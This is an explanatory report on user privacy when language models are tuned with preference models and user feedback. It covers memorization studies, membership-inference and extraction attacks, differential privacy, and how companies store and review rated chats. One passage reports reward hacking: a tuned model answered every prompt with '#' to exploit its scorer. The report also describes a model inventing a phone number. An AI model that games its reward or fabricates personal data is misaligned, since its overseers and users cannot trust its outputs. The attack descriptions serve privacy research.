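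A preference model can't be reused indefinitely either. The one trained on annotators' judgments for Meta's social chatbots was already much less accurate on comparisons from the month after its training data ended. Feedback goes out of date with both methods, though in live training it is usable only for hours.

A separate scorer is also easier to examine. Meta's engineers could give P[Love] a greeting followed by a farewell and see whether the farewell scored well, before tuning anything. Anyone with Copilot's filter could read the weight on each of its 11 inputs. Cursor's engineers can read their reward rules, which are probably easier to understand than a preference model with billions of parameters. But they can't use the rules to predict how users will react to a reply that no one has seen. To find out, they have to release the new version, which exposes customers to any mistakes.

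Live training also exposes the product's model more directly to customers' code. An accepted edit often repeats function names or whole lines from the surrounding files, and training makes the model more likely to produce that text. One edit in a very large batch has little influence, so the risk depends on how much code the model memorizes. A preference model would be trained on the same code, but the product's model would receive only its scores during tuning, provided the practice prompts came from somewhere else.

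Customers can opt out by turning on Privacy Mode. Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions and train on them only if the mode is off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The mode is on by default for teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. The reactions that train Composer therefore probably come mostly from people working outside such teams, whose habits may differ from those of programmers at large companies.

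Cursor also keeps some sessions long after they stop being useful for live training. In autumn 2026, an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier that ran some of its models, and copied stored agent sessions. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users whose settings allowed training. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that fewer than 0.05% of users without Privacy Mode were affected. Some sessions contained passwords or access keys that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used them to reach Cursor's internal tools. A company with a preference model has even more reason to keep such records, because it needs them whenever it retrains the model.

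## How much user text the tuned model memorizes

A model trained directly on users' code or chats may later reproduce parts of them for other people. Pappu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google, measured how often this happens when data trains the language model directly and when the same data trains only a preference model. Their study is the most direct test of the privacy argument for using a preference model. Their main language model, Gemini Nano-1, was small (1.8 billion parameters) and is now old (2023). The preference model had 220 million parameters. Later studies have tested parts of the result on newer models, and some found leaks that Pappu and colleagues' method would miss.

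### Telling a copy from a good guess

The obvious test for memorization is to give the model the beginning of a training example and check whether it produces the rest, though a good model can sometimes do that without having seen the example. For example, if a line of Python breaks off at `range(10`, any competent code model will add the closing bracket.

Pappu and colleagues therefore measured counterfactual memorization, which compares the trained model with a control model that never saw the example. They split each example into a prompt and a target, and had both models continue the prompt, always picking the most probable next token. They then calculated how far each continuation was from the target:

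$$d(a,b) = \frac{\text{edits needed to turn } a \text{ into } b}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

An example counts as memorized if this distance is at most 0.1 for the trained model and above 0.1 for the control. For a 50-character line, the threshold allows up to five edits. A strict version of this test would need a separate control model for every example, so they used one control, trained on public code, for all of them. They also excluded targets shorter than ten tokens and targets that closely resembled something in the prompt, since a model could copy them from there.

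### Synthetic code with planted file paths

Gemini Ultra wrote the test data, 6,554 Python programs for cryptographic tasks. The programs use a library that doesn't exist, so no model could have learned such code elsewhere. In 3,562 of them, the target is a random line, to test whether a model memorizes ordinary code.

Pappu and colleagues used the other 2,992 programs, each of which opens a file, to test whether the model memorizes personal information. In about half of them, they replaced the file's location with an invented path that looks private, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`. They labelled these programs as good and the ones with ordinary paths as bad. A preference model trained on these labels would reward private-looking paths, so tuning would push the language model towards them. They used only 100 invented paths, so each appeared in about 15 programs.

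### The central comparison

| Training method | Ordinary code memorized | Planted paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Preference model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

For ordinary code, the model memorized roughly 630 programs in the first row and 30 in the second. This was a fairly demanding test of the preference-model route, because the language model was also trained on prompts from the same programs. Pappu and colleagues again found little memorization of the preference data with the larger Gemini Pro, with a second code dataset, and with Anthropic's public comparisons of chat replies.

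The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, was over 1,000 times higher in direct fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. The two methods need different rates, but the fine-tuning rate seems to have been high enough to damage the model. On a standard benchmark, the fine-tuned model filled in a missing line of code correctly 51% of the time, compared with 71% for the control. No company would want to release such a model, and one fine-tuned more gently would probably memorize less. Another model that Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same programs, also for 18 passes, memorized only 9% of the ordinary code.

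The 50% figure for planted paths is also a poor guide to whether the model memorizes a detail that someone mentions once, because the model trained on each path about 270 times (15 copies over 18 passes).

IPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected replies, memorized ordinary code about as readily as fine-tuning did but reproduced almost none of the planted paths. Pappu and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may arise because IPO raises the probability of the preferred reply, relative to the rejected one, only by a fixed factor. A path that Gemma would almost never write could become a thousand times more probable and still be very unlikely to appear, while an ordinary line of code starts out much more probable. If so, IPO may be safer for rare personal details than its 18–20% memorization rate suggests. The comparison with reinforcement learning is inexact because the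 base models differed.

### Why a score carries so little text

Fine-tuning computes a loss on every token of the recorded reply, while reinforcement learning typically gets a single number for a whole reply, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out. Suppose the letter to the landlord about the broken boiler includes the six-digit code for the building's front door. Fine-tuning on the letter makes each correct digit more probable at every pass. A model tuned on scores has to write the code before the preference model can reward it. A random guess is right once in a million, so with four replies per attempt, the model would need about 250,000 attempts at this prompt to get the code right once. That is true even if the preference model has memorized the code and gives it the highest possible score.

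Tuning could still recover a number from user text if the preference model gave a slightly higher score for each correct digit, because it could then find the digits one at a time, with only ten options for each. The planted paths partly test this danger. The preference model clearly scored the programs containing them above the others, but the tuned model reproduced none of the paths.

The KL penalty could also have been responsible, since the base model had never seen the paths. Pappu and colleagues tested this by making the penalty much weaker. The tuned model then answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the ordinary programs, all of which had been labelled good, so the preference model had probably learned to reward comments. This reward hacking ruined the test, because a model that writes only "#" can't reproduce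 anything.

They repeated the experiment with a preference model trained only on the programs that open files. They found no memorized paths, even though the penalty was still weak and the tuning ran for 177 passes. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from how little information the score contains. Lambert similarly describes a built-in resistance to memorization when a model trains on its own outputs.

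### Prompts reused in tuning

Meta and OpenAI have both reused real users' prompts in tuning, and the tuned model could memorize them. To measure this risk separately, Pappu and colleagues tuned a model on prompts from the synthetic programs, using a preference model that had never seen those prompts. They then gave the tuned model 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it produced the next 50.

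The tuned model had memorized fewer than 0.5% of the prompts after 70 passes, even with a weak KL penalty, and fewer still with a stronger one. Raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled memorization after 14 passes. Gemini Pro memorized slightly more, but always less than 1%. These rates are low, but 0.5% of a million user prompts would be 5,000.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open model tuned with PPO on questions with known answers. When they gave it only the standard text that comes before a user's question, it wrote out some of its training questions word for word and then solved them. Tuning had made many of the questions more probable, in some cases raising the probability from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. This is surprising because PPO doesn't train the model to predict prompts, and Barbero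 and colleagues don't know why it happened. They give examples instead of a rate, so their finding doesn't contradict the 0.5%.

They also argue that comparing characters misses most near-copies. In tests on another open model's fine-tuning data, they found at least ten times as many by comparing meanings. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice question but changed some of the wrong answers. The two versions were 70% similar by characters, below the usual cutoff of 90% (equivalent to Pappu and colleagues' distance of 0.1).

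This way of measuring could make all the percentages in the central comparison too low, including those for direct fine-tuning. How much this matters depends on the secret. A door code with two wrong digits reveals little, but a close paraphrase of someone's account of their divorce can reveal as much as the original. Barbero and colleagues were mainly concerned with developers losing valuable training data, so they also counted reused question templates, which would rarely harm anyone's privacy.

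### Text memorized before tuning

A preference model can't protect text that the base model has already memorized. Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the synthetic programs, then tuned it with a preference model that had not been trained on them. Of the 319 ordinary programs memorized during fine-tuning, 43–47% were still memorized after preference tuning. The researchers call this most of the examples, but it is slightly less than half.

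The planted paths show the effect of the KL penalty more clearly. Fine-tuning had left the model reproducing them in 54.8% of completions.

| KL penalty | Planted paths still reproduced | Missing lines filled in correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.5) | 54.8% | 52% |
| Medium (0.1) | 46.8% | 43% |
| Weak (0.005) | 12.6% | 22% |

A strong penalty preserves both the base model's skills and the text it has memorized. A weak penalty lets the memorized text fade, but it also lets the model memorize more of its practice prompts, and here it more than halved the model's score on code completion. Weakening the penalty is therefore a poor way to remove user data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a review, lists as an open question whether anyone can predict which memorized examples will survive reinforcement learning.

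Tuning can also make private data that a model has already memorized easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) tests this with email addresses from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose internal emails are public. Zhang and Mireshghallah chose 200 employees whose addresses can't be guessed from their names by the usual patterns. They then trained three models on about 1,000 factual questions that contained no personal information, rewarding correct answers.

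Over repeated attempts, DeepSeek-V3.1 could produce 31 of the 200 addresses before this training and 74 afterwards. The two smaller models also leaked more after training. These results don't seem to come from lucky guessing, because the models produced none of 100 invented addresses in the same tests. DeepSeek's refusal rate didn't change, so a company that checked only refusals wouldn't have noticed the problem.

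These figures come from the point in training when each model recalled the most addresses. Training also used no KL penalty, and the reward favored recalling obscure facts, which may have made other obscure facts easier to recall. A preference model that rewards a friendly tone might not have this effect. But the result means that tuning on harmless data doesn't guarantee that earlier secrets stay hidden.

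### Detecting that a record was used

A model trained on user conversations can reveal something about a person even if it never repeats their words. In a membership-inference attack, someone who already has a text tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a chatbot serves people recovering from addiction, learning that a person's message was in its training data reveals that the person used the service.

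Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed such an attack for preference data. It compares the tuned model $\pi_\theta$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before preference tuning:

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. Suppose tuning raised the preferred reply's probability from 40% to 64% and lowered the rejected reply's from 60% to 36%. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.6, so $\Delta\rho$ is 1. If tuning had barely changed either probability, $\Delta\rho$ would be close to 0, which suggests the pair wasn't in the training data.

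The attack targeted Mistral-7B, tuned with either DPO or PPO on pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The table shows how often the attack ranks a training record above an unused one (the AUROC), where 0.5 is chance.

| What the attacker tries to detect | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Rejected reply | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Whole preference record | 0.93 | 0.52 |

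DPO is vulnerable to memorization because it trains the language model on the recorded replies, while PPO trains only the preference model on them. PPO's extra privacy didn't make the model worse, since the PPO version also got a higher average score from the preference model.

The difference depends on the task. When Feng and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B to write positive film reviews, the attack on whole records scored only 0.56 for DPO and 0.51 for PPO. They think a capable model learns such an easy task as a general rule, without fitting individual examples. The attack requires the tuned model's probabilities and a suitable reference model, which are easier to get for open models than for a commercial chatbot.

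PPO's 0.52 is less reassuring about reused prompts, because that attack tests for traces of recorded replies. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for traces of the prompts in models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. Attacks that test for fixed text scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The paper's own attack, which needs no recorded replies, scored between 0.71 and 0.84. It has the original and trained models answer the same prompt several times, then compares how often they succeed and how much the probabilities have changed.

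Training left the clearest traces on problems where it had changed the model's performance, and almost none on problems the original model could already solve. The attack needs both models' weights and a way to check answers. In the main tests, it also had labelled examples from the same source as the training data. The team cautions that the method doesn't carry over directly to subjective preferences. Still, even if one attack scores low, reused prompts may leave traces that a better attack would find.

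The rating can be sensitive too. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that a choice between two replies to a political or ethical question may reveal a person's beliefs, even if both replies are public. With DPO, an attacker who knows the two replies can guess which one the person chose by checking which became more probable after training.

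### What the preference model stores

Training a preference model on user feedback puts the private details into that model. In Pappu and colleagues' experiment, preference models trained on the planted paths scored programs containing those paths much higher than other programs. A preference model that hadn't trained on the paths scored both groups about the same. Someone with access to the scores could therefore test guesses about what the training data contained.

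Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) describe *What do Reward Models Memorize?* as the first study of memorization in preference models. They trained a 1-billion-parameter preference model on 25 different subsets of two public datasets. For each pair of replies, they compared how well the model predicted the person's choice when the pair was in its training data and when it wasn't. This applies the same counterfactual idea to choices instead of text.

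The preference models memorized clues about how researchers had collected the data. In one dataset, the strongest clue was which of 21 chat models had written each reply. In the other, the models memorized whether raters came from a second round of recruitment aimed at less educated participants. Verhoeven and colleagues were studying accuracy, so they didn't test whether an attacker could identify anyone, but the models learned this trait of the raters from the prompts and choices alone.

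A company can keep its preference model private and let the public use only the tuned model, which makes users' messages and choices harder to extract. An employee or intruder who obtained the preference model could still use it to test guesses about them, even if the tuned model never repeated any of them.

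## Adding a formal privacy guarantee to the preference model

Low memorization rates show that particular attacks failed, but a better attack may still succeed. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about a single record, even if the attacker obtains the preference model itself. Cho and Sun apply it only while training the preference model, which they then use to choose among the base model's replies.

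### What the guarantee promises

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $E$ of possible outcomes,

$$P(M(D)\in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in E) + \delta$$

Changing one record can therefore multiply the chance of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$.

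Suppose $\delta$ is 0, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and someone thinks there is an even chance that a particular chat was in the training data. Nothing they learn from the finished model can raise that probability above 73% (odds of 2.72:1). The limit is 62% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 88% at $\varepsilon = 2$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ it is 99.97%, which is almost no guarantee, although real attacks may leave them much less certain.

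The allowance $\delta$ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition. Cho and Sun set $\delta$ to $10^{-5}$ and trained on 32,000 records, so such a procedure would have a 27% chance of publishing at least one. Their training method doesn't publish records this way, but the definition alone wouldn't rule that out. Their theory suggests a much smaller value, at most $1/n^2$ for $n$ records, or about $10^{-9}$ here.

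The usual way to meet the definition is noisy gradient training. For each record, it computes a gradient, the change in the weights that would make the model fit that record better. It shortens any gradient above a fixed length to limit each record's influence on the weights. It then averages the gradients in a batch and adds enough random noise to hide the influence of any one record. Software tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps.

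### Protecting the rating or the whole record

Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. The patient's neurologist has suggested a different medication, and the patient asks a chatbot how often the switch succeeds. The message contains no name, but the age, job, location and diagnosis together might identify the patient.

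Cho and Sun chose record-level protection, which covers the prompt, both replies and the rating, because the most sensitive information here is in the prompt. Rating-level protection would have hidden only which of the two replies the patient preferred.

Protecting only the rating is much easier. A company can flip some ratings at random before training. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it would keep each true rating with a probability of 73% and reverse it otherwise. Jiang and colleagues, who developed a private version of DPO, found a way to do this without biasing the training. If the model currently has no preference between the two replies, their method at $\varepsilon = 1$ pushes it towards the chosen reply 73% of the time and away from it 27% of the time. Each push is about 2.2 times as strong as in ordinary DPO, so the average push is the same.

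They tested the method on Anthropic's public comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the tuned model favored the reply that people had chosen in 63.6% of unseen pairs, compared with 64.8% without privacy and 60.3% with simple flipping. When Jiang and colleagues instead protected whole records with noisy gradients, accuracy reached only 55%, even at $\varepsilon = 16$, a very weak guarantee. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) describes a method whose error, in theory and given enough data, shrinks at the same exponential rate with rating-level privacy as without it.

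Rating-level protection makes sense when the text is public and only the opinion is private, as in surveys. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) uses answers from the World Values Survey as preference data and warns that they may carry privacy risks even though the respondents are anonymous. Rating-level protection does little for the Parkinson's patient. Jiang and colleagues' procedure also begins by fine-tuning the language model on both replies in every pair. This step doesn't reveal which reply the person chose, but it makes all the recorded replies training targets. Jiang and colleagues say their method is insufficient when prompts or replies are sensitive.

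### Spending the privacy budget once

People often describe $\varepsilon$ as a budget because each new use of the same data adds to the total. If a company trains two models on the same records at $\varepsilon = 1$ each, the simplest calculation gives a combined guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$.

A company can do anything it likes with the output of a private procedure without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. This is the post-processing property. It follows from the definition, because a calculation that uses only the finished preference model can't reveal more about a record than the model does. A company could use a private preference model to score a billion replies, or publish the model's weights, without increasing $\varepsilon$.

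An earlier paper, *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023), used noisy gradients at all three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference model training and a version of PPO. It gave each stage its own part of the data and assumed that no person contributed to more than one part, so the privacy losses did not add up and the whole process had the same $\varepsilon$ as each stage. However, each stage had less data to learn from.

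Wu and colleagues explain that their privacy calculation wouldn't hold if noise were added only in the last stage, even though the public sees only the tuned model. That noise hides the influence of each practice prompt, but an ordinary preference model carries information from all its training records into every score, so every gradient in the last stage would depend on all of those records. If the preference model has a formal privacy guarantee, it can be used in the last stage like a public model.

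The results, on the now very old GPT-2 models, varied by task. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the largest one tested scored 3.20 for writing positive film reviews, close to the 3.32 it scored without privacy. An existing public model scored the reviews, so this task didn't need a private preference model. Summarization did need one, and private training raised the average score there from −0.06 to 1.06, compared with 1.49 without privacy.

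### Reused prompts fall outside the guarantee

Post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee only if later steps don't use the private data again. Suppose a company trains a preference model on users' records at $\varepsilon = 1$, then tunes the base model on practice prompts from the same users, including the Parkinson's patient's message. The preference model's scores are still safe to use, but the tuned model's weights now depend directly on the message, so the guarantee no longer limits what they reveal about it. Pappu and colleagues found that models memorized fewer than 1% of such prompts, but this doesn't guarantee that a model won't memorize a particular message.

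Meta and OpenAI both tuned models on real users' prompts, so making their preference models private would not have been enough to guarantee those users' privacy. A company that does this could also add noise to the gradients during tuning, as Wu and colleagues did. Or it could tune on prompts from staff or public datasets, which add no privacy risk for its users but may not resemble what they ask.

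Another option is to generate artificial prompts that resemble the real ones. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), a language model learns to write prompts by training on real ones with noisy gradients. It then produces a large set of synthetic prompts, and a noisy count of the kinds of things users ask determines which to keep. Both steps use private data, so they share a privacy budget, but tuning on the finished prompts uses no more of it. Human annotators can also work with synthetic prompts instead of real ones. The paper identifies annotators' access to users' messages as a risk that private training doesn't address.

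If a company also trains a private preference model on the same users' records, the two privacy losses add up. With $\varepsilon = 1$ for the prompts and $\varepsilon = 1$ for the preference model, the company can promise those users only $\varepsilon = 2$ overall.

### Choosing replies with a noisy preference model

Cho and Sun avoid the problem by leaving the language model's weights unchanged and using the private preference model only for best-of-N sampling. In one of their examples, a user asks for a chief executive's phone number. The base model didn't have the number, but it sometimes invented one. The preference model picked an invented number when it had 2 or 4 replies to choose from, and a refusal when it had 8, 16 or 32. Cho and Sun explain that a small set may contain no good refusal, and the preference model can only choose from the replies it is given.

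They give a mathematical reason for putting the noise in the preference model instead of the language model. Training a language model directly on a reply involves the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

If the reply is very improbable, the denominator is close to zero and the gradient can be enormous. Noisy gradient training then has to shorten it drastically, which distorts what the model learns. Cho and Sun's preference model keeps a pretrained language model frozen and trains only a final layer that turns its internal features into a score. The gradient for each comparison is no longer than the difference between the two replies' feature vectors, so it rarely needs shortening if the features have a limited size.

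The final layer also has only 2,049 weights, whereas Cho and Sun's private DPO method trains 102,400. Noise goes into every trained weight, so at the same setting the total noise is about seven times as large for DPO. Noise in a language model can also damage every reply it writes. The preference model only chooses among available replies, so the most harm noise can do there is make it pick the worst one.

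Tuning with the preference model can still produce a worse model than the base model. Cho and Sun ran simulations in which they knew the true preferences and could calculate the tuned model exactly. The table shows how often, in 30 runs at $\varepsilon = 1$, the tuned model was worse than the base model after allowing for the KL penalty. As before, $\eta$ is the weight on the scores.

| Setting | Private preference model only | Private DPO | Privacy at both stages |
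|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta = 0.5$, 100 comparisons | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| $\eta = 0.5$, 1,000 comparisons | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| $\eta = 2$, 100 comparisons | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| $\eta = 2$, 1,000 comparisons | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With 1,000 comparisons, Cho and Sun's method was the safest or tied for safest. But with 100 comparisons and a heavy weight $\eta$ on the scores, it failed much more often than private DPO, because a high $\eta$ amplifies the preference model's mistakes.

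Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, train the preference model in the ordinary way and instead add fresh random noise each time it chooses a reply. Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, because the scores come from a model that isn't private. In one test they allowed a total $\varepsilon$ of 50 for a series of mathematics questions, which is far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The method also assumes a known limit on how much one record can change any score, and it offers no protection if someone steals the preference model.

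Fresh noise does have a useful side effect: it can reduce the harm from answers that the preference model overrates. When a weak preference model chose among 4,096 answers to school mathematics problems, plain best-of-N sampling made accuracy 5.2% lower than the base model's. With noise, Jain and colleagues kept accuracy at or slightly above the base model's level, because the answer that the preference model overrated most was no longer chosen every time. Cho and Sun's noise doesn't help in this way because it is fixed in the preference model's weights, so each additional reply is another chance to find one that the model overrates.

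### How the cost falls with more data

Cho and Sun prove a limit on how far their tuned model falls short of the best one possible. With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, the shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{\eta d}{n} + \frac{\eta d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The left-hand term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the right-hand term is the cost of privacy. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the ordinary error and cuts the privacy cost to a quarter, so a company with enough feedback should barely notice the noise.

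They also prove that once $n$ is above roughly $d/\varepsilon$, no differentially private method can have a worst-case shortfall that shrinks at a faster rate than the limit for their own method. With 2,049 trained weights and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this threshold is about 4,100 comparisons. Below it, the limit for their method doesn't match the limit for all private methods, so a better method might exist. The limit for their method assumes that a weighted sum of the frozen model's features can fully describe what people like.

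The formula is a poor guide to how much data a company needs, because the constants it leaves out can be large. For 1,000 comparisons at $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives an error from privacy that is a thousandth of the ordinary error. But in Cho and Sun's simulations with 1,000 comparisons and $\eta = 1$, raising $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 2 reduced the shortfall from about 0.043 to 0.020, so more than half of the original shortfall must have come from the noise.

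### The test on Gemma

Cho and Sun then tried the method on real preferences, using Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained on 32,000 of Anthropic's comparisons and tested on another 8,000. They compared their private preference model with private DPO and with a simplified version of Wu and colleagues' approach. The simplified version trained a private preference model on half the data and privately tuned the language model on the other half. The table shows how often each method ranked the reply people chose above the one they rejected, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50%.

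| Method | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private preference model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Privacy at both stages | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The private preference model clearly learned something, but the comparison favors it. For the other two methods, Cho and Sun counted a success if the tuned language model gave the chosen reply a higher total probability than the rejected one. Long replies tend to have lower total probabilities, and the base model already assigned some replies higher probabilities than others, so this measure reflects much more than the effect of training. A fairer test would have measured how much training changed each reply's probability. Jiang and colleagues did this, and their result of 55% at $\varepsilon = 16$ suggests that private DPO does learn little when it protects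 whole records.

The advantage may also come partly from training so few weights. Cho and Sun acknowledge that the methods trained different numbers of weights, and they didn't test private DPO with a similarly small number.

Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point as $\varepsilon$ went from 0.5 to 2, so noise doesn't seem to be what limits the preference model's accuracy. Cho and Sun think the limit comes from the frozen features. They give no result for the same preference model without the privacy guarantee, which would show how much the guarantee reduced accuracy. For a rough comparison, Jiang and colleagues' models of about 3 billion parameters reached 62–66% with ordinary DPO on the full dataset.

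A preference model with 59% accuracy could still be useful, since Meta used a slightly less accurate one to raise click rates on advertisements. But apart from the phone-number example, Cho and Sun didn't test whether their preference model's choices improved the chatbot's replies.

### Larger models, repeat users and rare preferences

It isn't clear how well these results apply to the models companies use. Meta's P[Love] has 8 billion parameters, and noisy gradient training takes a lot of time and memory at that size because it needs a separate gradient for every record. Jiang and colleagues found that, for a 3-billion-parameter model, it took six times as long as ordinary DPO and needed more than 80 GB of memory on each chip. Training only a final layer avoids most of the extra time and memory, but it can't improve the features that the preference model depends on.

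The guarantee also applies to one record at a time, but many people leave feedback more than once. If someone contributes ten records at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each, the combined limit is $\varepsilon = 5$. An observer who started with a 50% belief that this person's data was used could then become 99.3% confident, compared with 62% for a single record. A company can cap the number of records from each person, as OpenAI did when it allowed up to 200 prompts per user, but 200 is far too high for this purpose. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) aims to protect each user instead of each record, which normally requires more noise or fewer records per person.

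Differential privacy also makes it hard to learn from small groups. Suppose only three people in the data have early-onset Parkinson's, and all three prefer answers that discuss side effects before success rates. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, their three ratings together can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most 4.5, leaving aside $\delta$. The preference model will probably learn what most people like and apply it to these three as well. Cho and Sun's proof that no private method can do much better relies on a case like this, where the only useful evidence comes from a rare situation. More data from other people doesn't help, and a company can't make an exception for these three patients without weakening their privacy.

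### Training on users' own devices

Differential privacy limits what a trained model reveals, but the company still collects the records. Federated learning can instead keep the records on users' phones or computers. Each device calculates a model update from its own data and sends only that update to a server, which combines it with the others. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) and *FedRLHF* (2024) apply federated learning to learning from human feedback, and *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) applies it to preference models for people whose tastes differ.

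A preference model like Cho and Sun's would partly suit this arrangement, because an update to its 2,049 weights takes up only about 8 kilobytes. But each phone would also have to run the frozen 2-billion-parameter model to calculate the features. An update can reveal something about the records used to compute it, so the system would still need noise, and preferably encryption that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Cho and Sun leave this combination for future work.

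## What a thumbs-up hands over: storage, human review and consent

A company has to collect rated chats to train a preference model on them, unless it trains on users' own devices. If a user taps thumbs-up on a letter about a broken boiler that includes a street address and a sick child's name, the company may keep those details for years and show them to paid reviewers.

### One click shares a whole conversation

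Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let people turn off training on their chats, but make an exception for chats that people rate. The table shows what happens when someone who has turned training off rates a reply, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | Claude (Anthropic) | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) |
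|---|---|---|---|
| What the rating covers | The entire conversation | The entire conversation | The last 24 hours of chats |
| Does it override the opt-out? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Storage of rated chats | Up to 5 years | No separate period given | Up to 3 years once reviewed |
| Stated uses | Evaluating the service, research, studying user behavior, training | Training | Human review, safety, improving products and machine learning |

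The exception can greatly extend storage. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* gives a 30-day retention period for people who don't allow training, so a thumbs-up can make storage about 60 times as long. Google normally keeps such chats for 72 hours, and three years is 365 times as long.

Google's exception also covers the most text. Someone who asks Gemini about a lump one morning and rates a recipe that evening sends Google both chats, including any uploads and connected-app data in them. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the conversation.

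Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on chats from users who had opted in. It now trains on users' chats unless they opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Even after an opt-out, Anthropic "will use" rated material for training, according to its consumer terms as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents.

A reasonable argument for the exception is that people who click thumbs-down presumably want the company to fix something, and it can't do that without seeing what went wrong. But they may think they are only giving an opinion on one reply. The chats they share may also be unusually intimate. At Meta, hearts were more common in emotional conversations and personal writing. If thumbs follow the same pattern, the stored chats will include more of these than a random sample would.

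An employee who rates a reply at work can share the employer's information. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years when someone rates a reply in its commercial products, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?*. OpenAI lets the employer decide whether developers can share feedback from its API Playground, and shows them a thumbs-down button only if their organization has enabled feedback sharing.

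Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe their use of feedback without distinguishing between training a preference model and training the chatbot directly. Anthropic's wording covers training its "AI models", and OpenAI's covers training "our models". Google says its reviewers also suggest better responses, which could be used to train the chatbot directly. A user who clicks thumbs-up has therefore agreed to both uses, and the company could switch between them without asking again.

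### The people who read the chats

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents, that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations.

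Reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows how they have used the chatbot and where they may live, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). A reviewer can therefore see personal details about a user even when the chat contains none.

Smith (2025) reported the same problem at Meta a year earlier, in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. Contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said that people shared private information, including their real names.

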